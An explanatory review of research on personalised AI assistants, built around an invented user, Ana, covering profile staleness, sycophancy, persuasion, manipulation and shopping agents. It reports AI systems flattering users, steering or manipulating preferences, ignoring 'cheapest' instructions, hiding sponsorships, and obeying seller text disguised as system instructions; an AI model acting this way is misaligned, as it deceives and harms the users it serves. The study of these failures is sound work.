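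The system lost its lead in security when attackers adapted their claims to it. Of those claims, 24.7 percent succeeded, compared with 22.1 percent against the filter that accepts only the user's messages, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Attacks by 12 outside testers succeeded 18.3 percent of the time. An assistant with access to Ana's $50,000 would need much stronger protection than either result shows.

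The evidence for genuine changes is also limited. Language models wrote the test episodes, which were only 12 to 20 turns long. On HorizonBench, which contains no false claims, CAPTURE scored 0.78 for revising beliefs, while the memory that favours recent entries scored 0.79. The researchers also replayed the histories of 40 real people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks. CAPTURE kept most of its lead, but whenever it asked a question, the researchers supplied the correct answer from the participants' labels. The paper, *DynamicMem* and *VitaBench 2.0* are all preprints, which do not require peer review.

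### Expiry dates

The simplest remedy for a stale profile is to trust each entry less as it ages. CAPTURE multiplies an entry's confidence by exp(-γt), where t is the number of days since something last confirmed the entry and γ is the decay rate (not risk aversion). For lasting preferences, γ is 0.01 per day, so confidence halves in about 69 days. Ana's "moderate" entry would keep only about 16 percent of its original confidence from mid-January to mid-July.

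Low confidence does not remove an entry, however. When CAPTURE selects memories, similarity to the question makes up 55 percent of the score and faded confidence only 20 percent, so the "moderate" entry could still rank first.

Deleting the entry might be worse, because the assistant might then invest Ana's money using the model's default level of risk. Checking an entry when it expires is safer than deleting it.

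Expiry dates also work poorly for sudden changes such as Ana's resignation. A six-month date would have come weeks too late, while a monthly one would have raised four or five false alarms first. Ana could not easily have chosen the date herself either, because people tend to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, according to earlier research that Li and colleagues cite.

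Expiry works much better for temporary wishes. An instruction such as "Keep everything in cash until the election" states its own end date, and the assistant can forget it then without doing harm.

### Separate layers for lasting and passing preferences

CAPTURE stores lasting preferences, setting-specific preferences and short-term goals in separate layers. Confidence in a setting-specific preference halves in about a week, and confidence in a short-term goal halves in a day and a half. CAPTURE overwrites a lasting preference only after confident statements from the user in two separate sessions, or three statements in one session. A nervous remark from Ana during a market fall would be stored alongside her "moderate" entry for a few days without replacing it.

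Without the layers, the system followed 5.4 percentage points fewer genuine changes. The layers helped most when a user wanted different things in different settings. CAPTURE correctly limited a preference to one setting in 71 percent of such cases, compared with 4 percent for the memory that simply replaces old entries.

But software has to put each remark in the right layer, and CAPTURE's software chose the right timescale only 79 percent of the time. "I'd rather be careful for now" could refer to this week or to the two years it takes Ana to build a business. Quarantine can also fail, because the system discards a quarantined claim after 14 days unless something confirms it. That may work for someone who chats about work every day. But Ana might mention her investments four times a year, so the system could discard a real change of mind before she had any reason to repeat it.

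A financial assistant could reduce risk after a single request but require confirmation before increasing it, since a week spent in cash unnecessarily usually costs little. The rule would still need limits, because selling everything during a crash can be expensive.

### Asking the user

Asking the user adds information that no filter can extract from the old record. Hossain and colleagues calculate when asking is worthwhile. If genuine and false claims are equally likely, the best filter is wrong (1 - δ)/2 of the time, or 35 percent when δ is 0.3. Asking is better if the chance of a wrong answer, plus the harm of the interruption as a fraction of the harm of a mistake, is below that error rate. An interruption may not be worthwhile to settle which tea to order, but it is trivial compared with an unwanted trade of several thousand dollars.

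The calculation assumes that an attacker cannot tamper with the answer. It also assumes that the user knows what she wants, which is doubtful on the day of a market crash.

In tests, being able to ask questions raised the share of genuine changes that CAPTURE followed by 3.6 percentage points, and it asked in about 8 percent of interactions. HorizonBench also supports asking, since a single sentence stating the change helped both of the newest models. They were still unreliable even with that sentence, and Astra chose the right reply only 49 percent of the time.

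Getting an assistant to notice that it needs to ask is harder. VitaBench 2.0 includes a user who wants strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon. He asks for a coffee before a meeting but doesn't say when the meeting is, so the agent should ask. The Claude models averaged 27 percent on tasks with missing information like this and 46 percent on ordinary personalised tasks. The DeepSeek and GLM models showed similar gaps.

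Ana's assistant could avoid this problem by recording what each entry depends on. HorizonBench's simulator already links related preferences so that one event can change several at once. A profile could similarly link "moderate risk-taker" to "earns a salary". When the job entry changed in June, the software would mark the risk entry as doubtful and hold any trades that relied on it until Ana had answered a question. None of the four studies tested this remedy, and it would fail if the assistant never recorded the link or the job change. But the model would not have to infer how leaving work had changed her, and the question could be about something she knows for certain, such as how much of the $50,000 she will need in the next year.

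## How an assistant can change the preferences it models

Asking Ana what she wants works only if the answer is her own. By July she may have read the assistant's suggestions for months, and they may have changed what she chooses or even what she wants. If so, the assistant will record her changed choices and answers as evidence about her.

### How a small error grows

The profile affects what the assistant suggests, and people often accept suggestions because accepting is easy. The assistant then adds each choice to the profile, so each choice affects the next suggestion.

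Suppose that every week Ana puts a small sum into either a cautious fund or a bold one. She has no preference between them, but four times out of five she accepts the assistant's suggestion. Her profile starts with 25 choices she made on her own, 13 of which happened to be bold. From then on, the assistant always suggests the fund she has chosen more often.

| Choices in the profile | Bold choices | Share that are bold | Error |
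|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13 | 52% | 2 points |
| 50 | 33 | 66% | 16 points |
| 125 | 93 | 74% | 24 points |

The share will keep rising towards 80 percent, although her true preference is 50 percent. If just one of the 13 bold choices had been cautious, the assistant would have started by suggesting the cautious fund, and the share would have fallen towards 20 percent.

The assistant now predicts 80 percent of Ana's choices, compared with 50 percent if she were choosing alone, so by the usual measure it has become a better twin. But it has only learned how often she accepts suggestions. It could avoid this error by alternating which of the two funds it suggests each week. Ana would then choose the bold fund 80 percent of the time in weeks when it was suggested and 20 percent in the other weeks, which averages to the correct 50 percent. However, someone with a real preference would get the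 wrong suggestion every other week. A less disruptive remedy is to record which choices followed a suggestion and give them less weight.

Ana's preference never changes in this example, but after two years of mostly bold funds she might get used to large swings and come to like them. The profile would then be accurate because the assistant had changed her. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on recommender systems, such as those that choose videos, which raises the same concern that personalisation can shape preferences instead of adapting to them.

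### Earlier, present or later preferences

If an assistant's actions can change what its user wants, "do what the user wants" is an incomplete instruction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. AI training usually assumes a single fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the person values it, but the paper's model lets this rule change.

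At each step, the world has a state s and the person has a cognitive state θ (theta), which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant takes an action a, which can change both. A person in state θ scores the step as R_θ(s, a, s′), where s′ is the new state of the world. If Ana's θ changes between January and July, she can give the same action a high score in January and a low one in July, and the designer has to decide which score counts.

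| Preferences served | What the assistant maximises | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | All steps, scored by the person's initial preferences | It holds the person to a view they have outgrown |
| Present | Each step, scored by the preferences the person has at that step | It gains by moving the person to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Later | All steps, scored by the person's final preferences | It can justify any influence that the person ends up approving of |

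An assistant that served Ana's January preferences would keep half her money in stocks after she left her job and have a reason to talk her out of her new caution. Serving a person's earlier preferences can also lead the person to abandon them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. His assistant persuades him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

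An assistant that serves its user's present preferences can also influence what they become, so this approach is less respectful than it sounds. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The first one he sees scores -100 because he dislikes it, but it also makes him a believer, so each later one scores +100. The total is positive by the third, so an assistant that plans at least three steps ahead to maximize it will convert him.

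The mean-variance formula creates a similar incentive with Ana. Investing in the best portfolio instead of the safe account is worth $320 a year to her if her risk aversion (γ) is 6, but about $640 if it is 3. An assistant scored on her satisfaction could double its score by making her less cautious, without finding her a better investment.

An assistant that tries to satisfy its user's later preferences can end up changing them for the worse, even though people often understand a decision better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her does, so it helps her order fast food. She ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues say the usual way of training chatbots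 has a similar weakness. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a higher rating by flattering them or hiding information.

Having the assistant plan over a shorter period does not reliably prevent harmful influence. It rules out slow persuasion, but some harmful influence, such as clickbait, works immediately.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. The safest lets the assistant act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. The assistant could move Ana to a cheaper version of the same fund, but it couldn't cut her stocks from 51 to 26 percent, because someone with a γ of 3 would be worse off. It would therefore leave her in the outdated portfolio.

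These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. They also assume that the assistant knows all the person's possible preferences. Real assistants know much less, which makes the choice harder.

### Agreement and stored memories

An assistant can also strengthen a preference just by agreeing with it. This is one risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If Ana says during a cheerful week that she could handle more risk and the assistant praises her confidence, she may repeat the claim more firmly, and her profile will then contain two statements that she can handle more risk.

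Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether knowing the user makes models more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each description ended by asking whether the writer had been wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

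| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

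Personal context does not always make a model more sycophantic. GPT-5.1's rate was about the same with either kind of context, though at 41 percent it was not low. Some of the increase in other models was unrelated to the user, since long conversations on unrelated subjects raised Llama's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9.

The prompt that supplied the memory profile also told the model to personalise its answer, so that instruction may explain part of the large increases in the last column. Jain and colleagues built the profiles with a simple method from earlier research because they could not test the companies' own memory features directly. All five models date from 2025.

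A model can also be sycophantic in a subtler way, by explaining a subject from the user's point of view without openly agreeing. Students rated how closely explanations of political topics by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini matched their own views. Giving a model the student's conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it had inferred nothing. A better profile could therefore make this kind of sycophancy worse.

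#### When memory drops the correction

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems with the full conversations they condense. Their benchmark, MIST, contains 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each one, language models wrote a conversation in which a user expressed a plausible misconception or a dubious moral view. The researchers asked models the question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with the memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. They measured how often a model switched to the wrong answer the user favoured after answering correctly with no context.

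| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The other four models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6 percent of cases with the whole conversation and in 40.2 percent with Mem0's memories.

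Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to how these systems extract memories, which tends to keep short statements of what the user said and lose the context that corrected them. Suppose Ana says that stocks always recover within a year, and the assistant explains that some falls have lasted much longer. The memory system may store only her belief, and in the next conversation the model will receive the mistake without the correction.

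The rate depends heavily on how the user responds to a correction. When the simulated users accepted that they had been wrong, the rate on moral dilemmas fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent with Mem0 and from 31.0 to 5.8 percent with MemOS. Stored memories could also help when the user was right and the model was initially wrong, leading it to the correct answer in about 40 percent of science questions and at least 72 percent of moral ones. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by storing the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's, or by summarising the whole exchange.

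The moral results may overstate the problem. A model with a user's moral view in its memory could interpret a moral question as a request to answer from that view. That interpretation is less plausible for factual questions, where the increases were only two or three points. Ana's questions about money include both kinds, since a fund's fee is a fact but the right amount of risk depends partly on what she values.

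#### Separating the profile from other context

A model may become more agreeable because it has information about the user, because the prompt contains personal material of any sort, or because the prompt is long. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated these explanations. The researchers tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement with an invented user. They measured inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim that needs correction or at least qualification.

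| Material placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same user | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long conversations containing personal material, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Long conversation about science, maths and coding | -1.45 points |
| Profile of the same user, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 points |

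A profile that matched the user had a much larger effect than length or a profile of someone else. The effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the question. Personal conversation also had a small effect, even when it came from a different user.

All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. The average increase was almost identical for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims, so higher stakes evidently did not make the models more careful with a profile.

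Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the messages to provoke agreement, so the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also aimed each message at a particular invented user, so someone else's profile may have had little effect partly because it was irrelevant to the message. They suggest that memory systems might leave the profile out when a question calls for factual correction. That could work for a question about fees, but Ana's assistant needs her profile when she asks how much risk to take.

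### What a profile adds to persuasion

Models can be very persuasive without knowing anything about the person they are talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy issues, the AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. The AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations for Save the Children.

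The advantage seems to come from how much information a model can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received further coaching.

To find out what a profile adds, researchers have to compare the same model with and without personal data. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an often-cited study, did this with GPT-4 in debates involving 820 people. With personal information, GPT-4 had 81.7 percent higher odds than human debaters of moving an opponent towards its position. Without it, the odds were 21.3 percent higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. Dividing the first odds by the second suggests that the information itself raised them by about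 50 percent. That estimate is very uncertain because each condition had only 150 debates, and one significant and one non-significant result do not prove that the two differ.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. It had 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 British adults and tested three ways of personalising the arguments. All three used people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and two also used facts such as age and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had about five times the average effect of personalisation, adding 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

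Results on charitable giving are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. Appeals based on false information about the reader did worse than generic ones in both studies, so an inaccurate profile may make a model less persuasive than no profile. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Hackenburg and Margetts that found no benefit from personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected people's trust without consistently changing their donations. This is a reason to measure what people do as well as how they feel about the chatbot.

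The best evidence suggests that personal data does little to help a model change someone's political opinions in a single conversation. But none of these experiments gave a model months of one person's worries, spending and unguarded remarks, so the profile held by an assistant like Ana's could make it more persuasive. The assistant also has many chances to persuade her. Even if the profile does not improve its arguments, it could help the assistant choose when to raise a subject.

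The trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind lasted longer but did not test persuasion. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that either remembered earlier sessions, had a summary of a survey they had completed, or knew nothing about them. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they thought it was, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did change how people sought advice and shared information, and memory had different effects from the survey summary. A researcher who only compared people before and after they used a personalised assistant could therefore mistake the effect of familiarity for the effect of personalisation.

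### When advice becomes manipulation

Manipulation is influence that gets around a person's judgement, for instance by deceiving her or exploiting a moment when she can't think clearly. Legitimate advice gives her reasons she can check and reject. Philosophers dispute exactly where the boundary lies, but a practical test is whether the influence would still work if she understood how it worked and whose interests it served.

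Suppose Ana's assistant points out that she no longer has a salary, shows her how much rent she could no longer pay if stocks fell 30 percent, and recommends holding less in stocks. It has used her profile and may change her preference, but this is legitimate advice. Suppose instead that the assistant has learned that she agrees to almost anything after a bad day in the markets, and it waits for one before recommending an expensive "protected" fund that pays the assistant's provider a commission. This is manipulation, even if every statement about the fund is true. It would probably fail if she knew about the timing and the commission.

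This definition does not require an intention to manipulate. A company might train an assistant to get more of its suggestions accepted, and the training could favour suggestions made on the user's bad days, even if nobody planned that.

To judge whether the assistant manipulated Ana, it is more useful to examine how it influenced her than whether she approved. Her approval afterwards would not settle the question, since Alice also ended up satisfied. Her approval beforehand is not decisive either, because in January she might have rejected sensible advice that she needed by July. The mathematics of Carroll and colleagues cannot distinguish manipulation from other influence. They point out that changing the story behind Bob's example, but none of the numbers, can make the influence seem desirable.

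Influencing someone's preferences is not wrong in itself. Human advisers and advertisers do it, as do teachers and therapists, and people pay teachers and therapists for it. A good financial adviser who talks a client out of selling in a panic has helped her, and an assistant that did the same should get the same credit.

Advertising in a conversation can be much more persuasive than a sponsored search result. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, after secretly marking one book in five as sponsored. When a search engine placed sponsored books near the top, people chose one 22.4 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8 percent. It rose to 61.2 percent when the researchers told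 the chatbot to persuade people to choose them.

With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, people still chose a sponsored book 55.5 percent of the time, a decrease that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, people chose a sponsored book 40.7 percent of the time, and only 14.6 percent reported noticing any bias.

The experiment also included a version of the test for manipulation. People could keep their book or exchange it for $1, and they chose again after learning which books were sponsored. In the three groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only 30 to 39 percent had kept it at first, so the number keeping it fell by a net of roughly one in seven. Most people stood by their choice, but choosing a free e-book is a minor decision.

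Salvi and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's profile of each person, so the profile cannot explain their result. They also did not compare the chatbot with a human salesperson, so the result does not show that a chatbot is more manipulative than a broker on commission.

A personal twin differs from the broker and the advertisement because it also keeps the record of what its user wants. If a broker talks Ana into a riskier fund, she can ask another adviser, who will start by asking about her circumstances. If her assistant talks her into it, her profile may then describe her as someone who likes risk, and the assistant will use that description for later decisions. To limit this, the assistant could ask for her view before giving its own and store both with their dates. The provider could also withhold suggestions from a random group of consenting users for a few months. If the other users'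 preferences moved steadily towards products that earned the provider more, and this group's did not, that would be good evidence that the assistant was causing the change.

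## What happens when an agent shops and bargains with private knowledge of its user

An assistant can cost Ana money without changing what she wants. Suppose her health insurance through work ends in June, and she asks her assistant to find a plan she can buy herself. Its records show that she has $50,000 invested. If it treats that as a sign she can pay more, it may recommend more expensive plans than it would to someone else who asked the same question.

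Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether agents use their users' private information against the users' interests or instructions, which they call adversarial delegation. The term does not imply that the agent intends harm. The researchers measured only how its recommendations changed with the information it had.

### 32 users called Alex

The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had a fortunate and an unfortunate version, and the 32 users covered every combination. Half were wealthy and half were poor, and some were senior executives who lived paycheck to paycheck.

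An agent searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. The options were flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance plans in Colorado ($85 to $1,350 a month) or doctoral programmes in computer science. Prices were the same for everyone. Users asked for any suitable option, the cheapest, the best, or one within a set limit, and never mentioned their finances in their requests.

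The researchers varied what the agent could learn about the user. In some trials it knew nothing, and in some it received the whole profile. In others it could look up the five attributes, sometimes with one blocked, or read some or all of ten emails. They ran about 325,000 trials across 13 models.

The main measure was the gap in average recommended price:

gap = mean price for wealthy users - mean price for poor users

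Every wealthy user had a poor counterpart with the same other four attributes, so a consistent gap must come from the information about finances.

Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users than to other users in every domain where their results were usable. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps overall, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, which adds up to about $3,400 a year for insurance. GPT-5.5 had gaps of $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance. Among the three sizes of GPT-5, the flight gap grew from $13 for the smallest to $107 for the largest. The smallest usually looked up the user's finances too but hardly acted on them, so an agent can have this information without using it to choose what to recommend.

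Most of the price gap between wealthy and poor users came from higher prices for the wealthy. Agents with private information recommended flights that cost wealthy users $85 more, and poor users $51 less, than agents without it. For insurance, wealthy users' recommendations cost $172 more and poor users' cost $14 less, though the $14 difference could be due to chance. Models from different companies tended to recommend higher prices to the same users, so a second company's model may not be an independent check on the first.

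### A dearer suggestion or a broken instruction

A price gap does not prove that anyone lost out, because the more expensive flights were more often direct or in a better cabin, and some wealthy travellers would gladly pay for that. The paper's formal definition of adversarial delegation is too broad because it covers any tendency to recommend higher prices to wealthier users, including recommendations that suit them.

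The insurance results are harder to defend as good advice. Wealthy users tended to get plans with lower deductibles (what a patient pays before the insurer contributes), even though they can cover a large medical bill from savings. Someone like Ana, who can no longer absorb as large a loss, may need a low deductible more, if she can afford the monthly premium.

The clearest failures came when users asked for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Opus 4.8. (The $208 is the difference between the two groups, although the paper's discussion section describes it as the excess over the cheapest flight.) The wealthy users might have enjoyed the more expensive flights, but they had asked for the cheapest. Users were seldom told that a cheaper flight existed or that their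 wealth had influenced the choice.

The $20 gaps are weaker evidence because the average covers five flights. An agent could put the $91 flight first for everybody and vary only the other four.

A numerical limit worked better than the word "cheapest". When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that a model with a profile interprets "cheapest" as the cheapest option that such a person would want, whereas $200 means the same for everyone. Part of the improvement follows from the limit itself, because an agent that obeys it can only recommend flights costing between $91 and $200, so the gap cannot exceed $109. To set a useful limit, Ana would have to know roughly what a flight should cost, since a limit of $650 would still allow a business-class ticket. The limit was also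 only a request in the prompt, and nothing enforced it.

Surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set different prices for different buyers, produces a similar result from the seller's side. Priyanshu and colleagues cite preliminary findings from January 2025 in which the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, described a wide range of personal data used for this purpose. Two customers can detect surveillance pricing by comparing their prices for the same seat. If their own agents steer them to different seats, that comparison won't reveal it.

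### Why hiding one attribute was not enough

Blocking the agent's access to the user's finances almost closed the gap. Blocking employment widened it for the models below, and blocking the other attributes generally left most of it.

| Insurance gap, dollars a month | Full profile | Finances hidden | Employment hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 284 | -9 | 317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 217 | -3 | 246 |
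| GPT-5 | 191 | -1 | 210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 122 | -14 | 171 |

(One passage of the paper gives $151 for GPT-5.5 with employment hidden. The $171 is almost certainly right, because it appears in the full results and matches the reported increase of 40 percent.)

The experiment's design made the results in the middle column almost inevitable. The wealthy and poor groups had the same mix of jobs, neighbourhoods and health problems, so an agent that couldn't see finances had no way to tell the groups apart. In real life, these attributes are related to wealth. An agent that couldn't see Ana's savings could still guess them from her address and former job, so hiding the balance would probably protect her less than it protected Alex.

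The increases in the last column probably have a related cause. When an agent sees an executive with money troubles, the job and the finances give it conflicting signals. When the job is hidden, the agent sees only the finances, so they have more influence.

With the profile removed but all ten emails in the inbox available, the flight gap was still, on average, about a third as large as with the profile. Two of the emails were explicitly about money, and one tax message mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or a salary of $31,400. The experiment shows that agents look for such emails and use them for an unrelated purchase. This breaches contextual integrity, the principle that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where the user gave it. Because the emails were so explicit, the experiment does not show that agents can work out someone's wealth from faint clues.

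Reading fewer emails sometimes made the gap larger. With a limit of two, Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $248, compared with $59 for the full inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from $175 to $91. Gemini nearly always opened the two financial emails first, so with a limit of two it rarely read anything else. An assistant that retrieves only a few entries from a long memory might have the same problem, but the study did not test lasting memory.

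It also had no real users and no conversation after the first request, so Alex could not object to the price. It tested only two levels of wealth, both rather extreme. Ana's $50,000 falls between them, so the gaps probably overstate how far an agent would steer her. They are still good evidence that more personal information can make an agent follow an instruction less closely.

### Mistakes that need no profile

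Agents also make poor purchases when they know nothing about the user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop that displayed eight products. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9 percent of the time. When the only difference was that one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 15 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 29 percent.

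A product's position on the page affected the agents' choices far more than it should have. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row helped its seller as much as halving the price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

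These are 2025 models, and the bias may be shrinking. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position influences the final choice mainly when a model does little reasoning first. But changing the model can also shift the bias to a different position. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. An update could therefore change Ana's purchases even if she and her profile stayed the same.

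Sellers can take advantage of this. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. Sales rose significantly in a quarter of the cases, and in one of them the share of agents choosing a mousepad rose by almost 22 percentage points.

### When the seller has an agent too

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents represented both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that served a certain dish and had live music. It questioned the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The study scored a purchase as its value to the customer minus the price, and the value was zero if any requirement was unmet.

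GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches. But when agents had to search for themselves, more results led to worse purchases. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total benefit by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

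A bias towards the first offer may explain part of this. Every model accepted the first offer it received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, and almost never accepted the third. In such a market, a business gains more by replying quickly than by lowering its price. A marketplace could reduce the advantage of replying first by holding back offers until several had arrived.

Weaker agents were also easier to cheat. Some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards, false warnings about competitors, or text disguised as a system instruction to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent every payment to the businesses that used disguised instructions.

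In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then traded on their behalf, with a budget of $100 per person, and never checked with them before agreeing to a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

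Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The participants didn't know about the difference, or which version would count. (It was one of the all-Opus versions, so nobody lost money because of Haiku.)

People with Haiku completed about two fewer deals than people with Opus, sold the same item for $2.68 less and paid $2.45 more. The average price was $20, so each price difference was roughly an eighth of it. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of bargaining between agents in consumer markets, similarly describes trade as an "imbalanced game" when one agent is more capable.

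The participants mostly did not seem to notice. They rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could be chance, but the group is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. Participants also saw the results of all four markets before they answered, whereas Ana would see one price and have nothing to compare it with.

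Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that difference came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher. As with the $200 flight limit, a number seems to have influenced the agents more than a description of what the person wanted.

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had predicted his taste correctly but had no information that he already had the board.

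The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and they traded cheap items with colleagues. A business that bargains with thousands of customers has more to gain than they did from finding weaknesses in the customers' agents. The experiment also did not test whether agents give away their users' secrets. If Ana has to sell something quickly to pay her rent, her agent needs to know that, but a buyer who learned it would offer less.

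### Whose agent is it?

So far, the agents had no reason to favour a particular seller. A company that provides an agent may have one, if it earns commissions, sells advertising or owns a shop. Suppose an agent picks the option with the highest total of

value to the user + λ × payment to the provider

where λ (lambda) is the weight that the provider's income carries. With λ at zero, the agent works only for Ana. With λ at 0.5, a $100 commission outweighs up to $50 of extra cost to her. Even a tiny λ decides between two funds that suit her equally well, which costs her nothing. The trouble is that she can't see λ, and could easily overlook a $50 difference in a fund's annual charges.

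An agent can behave as if this formula applied even if no one has written it down. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study in which a model worked as a booking assistant for a travel site. Its instructions mentioned the site's sponsorship deals with three airlines. A customer wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a flight on another airline with a similar schedule for $500 to $700.

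Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent. In another test, where the customer had already chosen the cheaper airline, the models brought up a sponsored alternative in 42 percent of trials. When they did, they failed to make the sponsorship clear 72 percent of the time.

In the imitation shop, by contrast, a "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, probably because the information came from a different source. The label was part of the seller's listing, and the agents apparently discounted it as advertising. The sponsorship deals appeared in the operator's instructions, which models learn to follow. An agent may therefore resist other companies' advertisements fairly well but its own provider's poorly.

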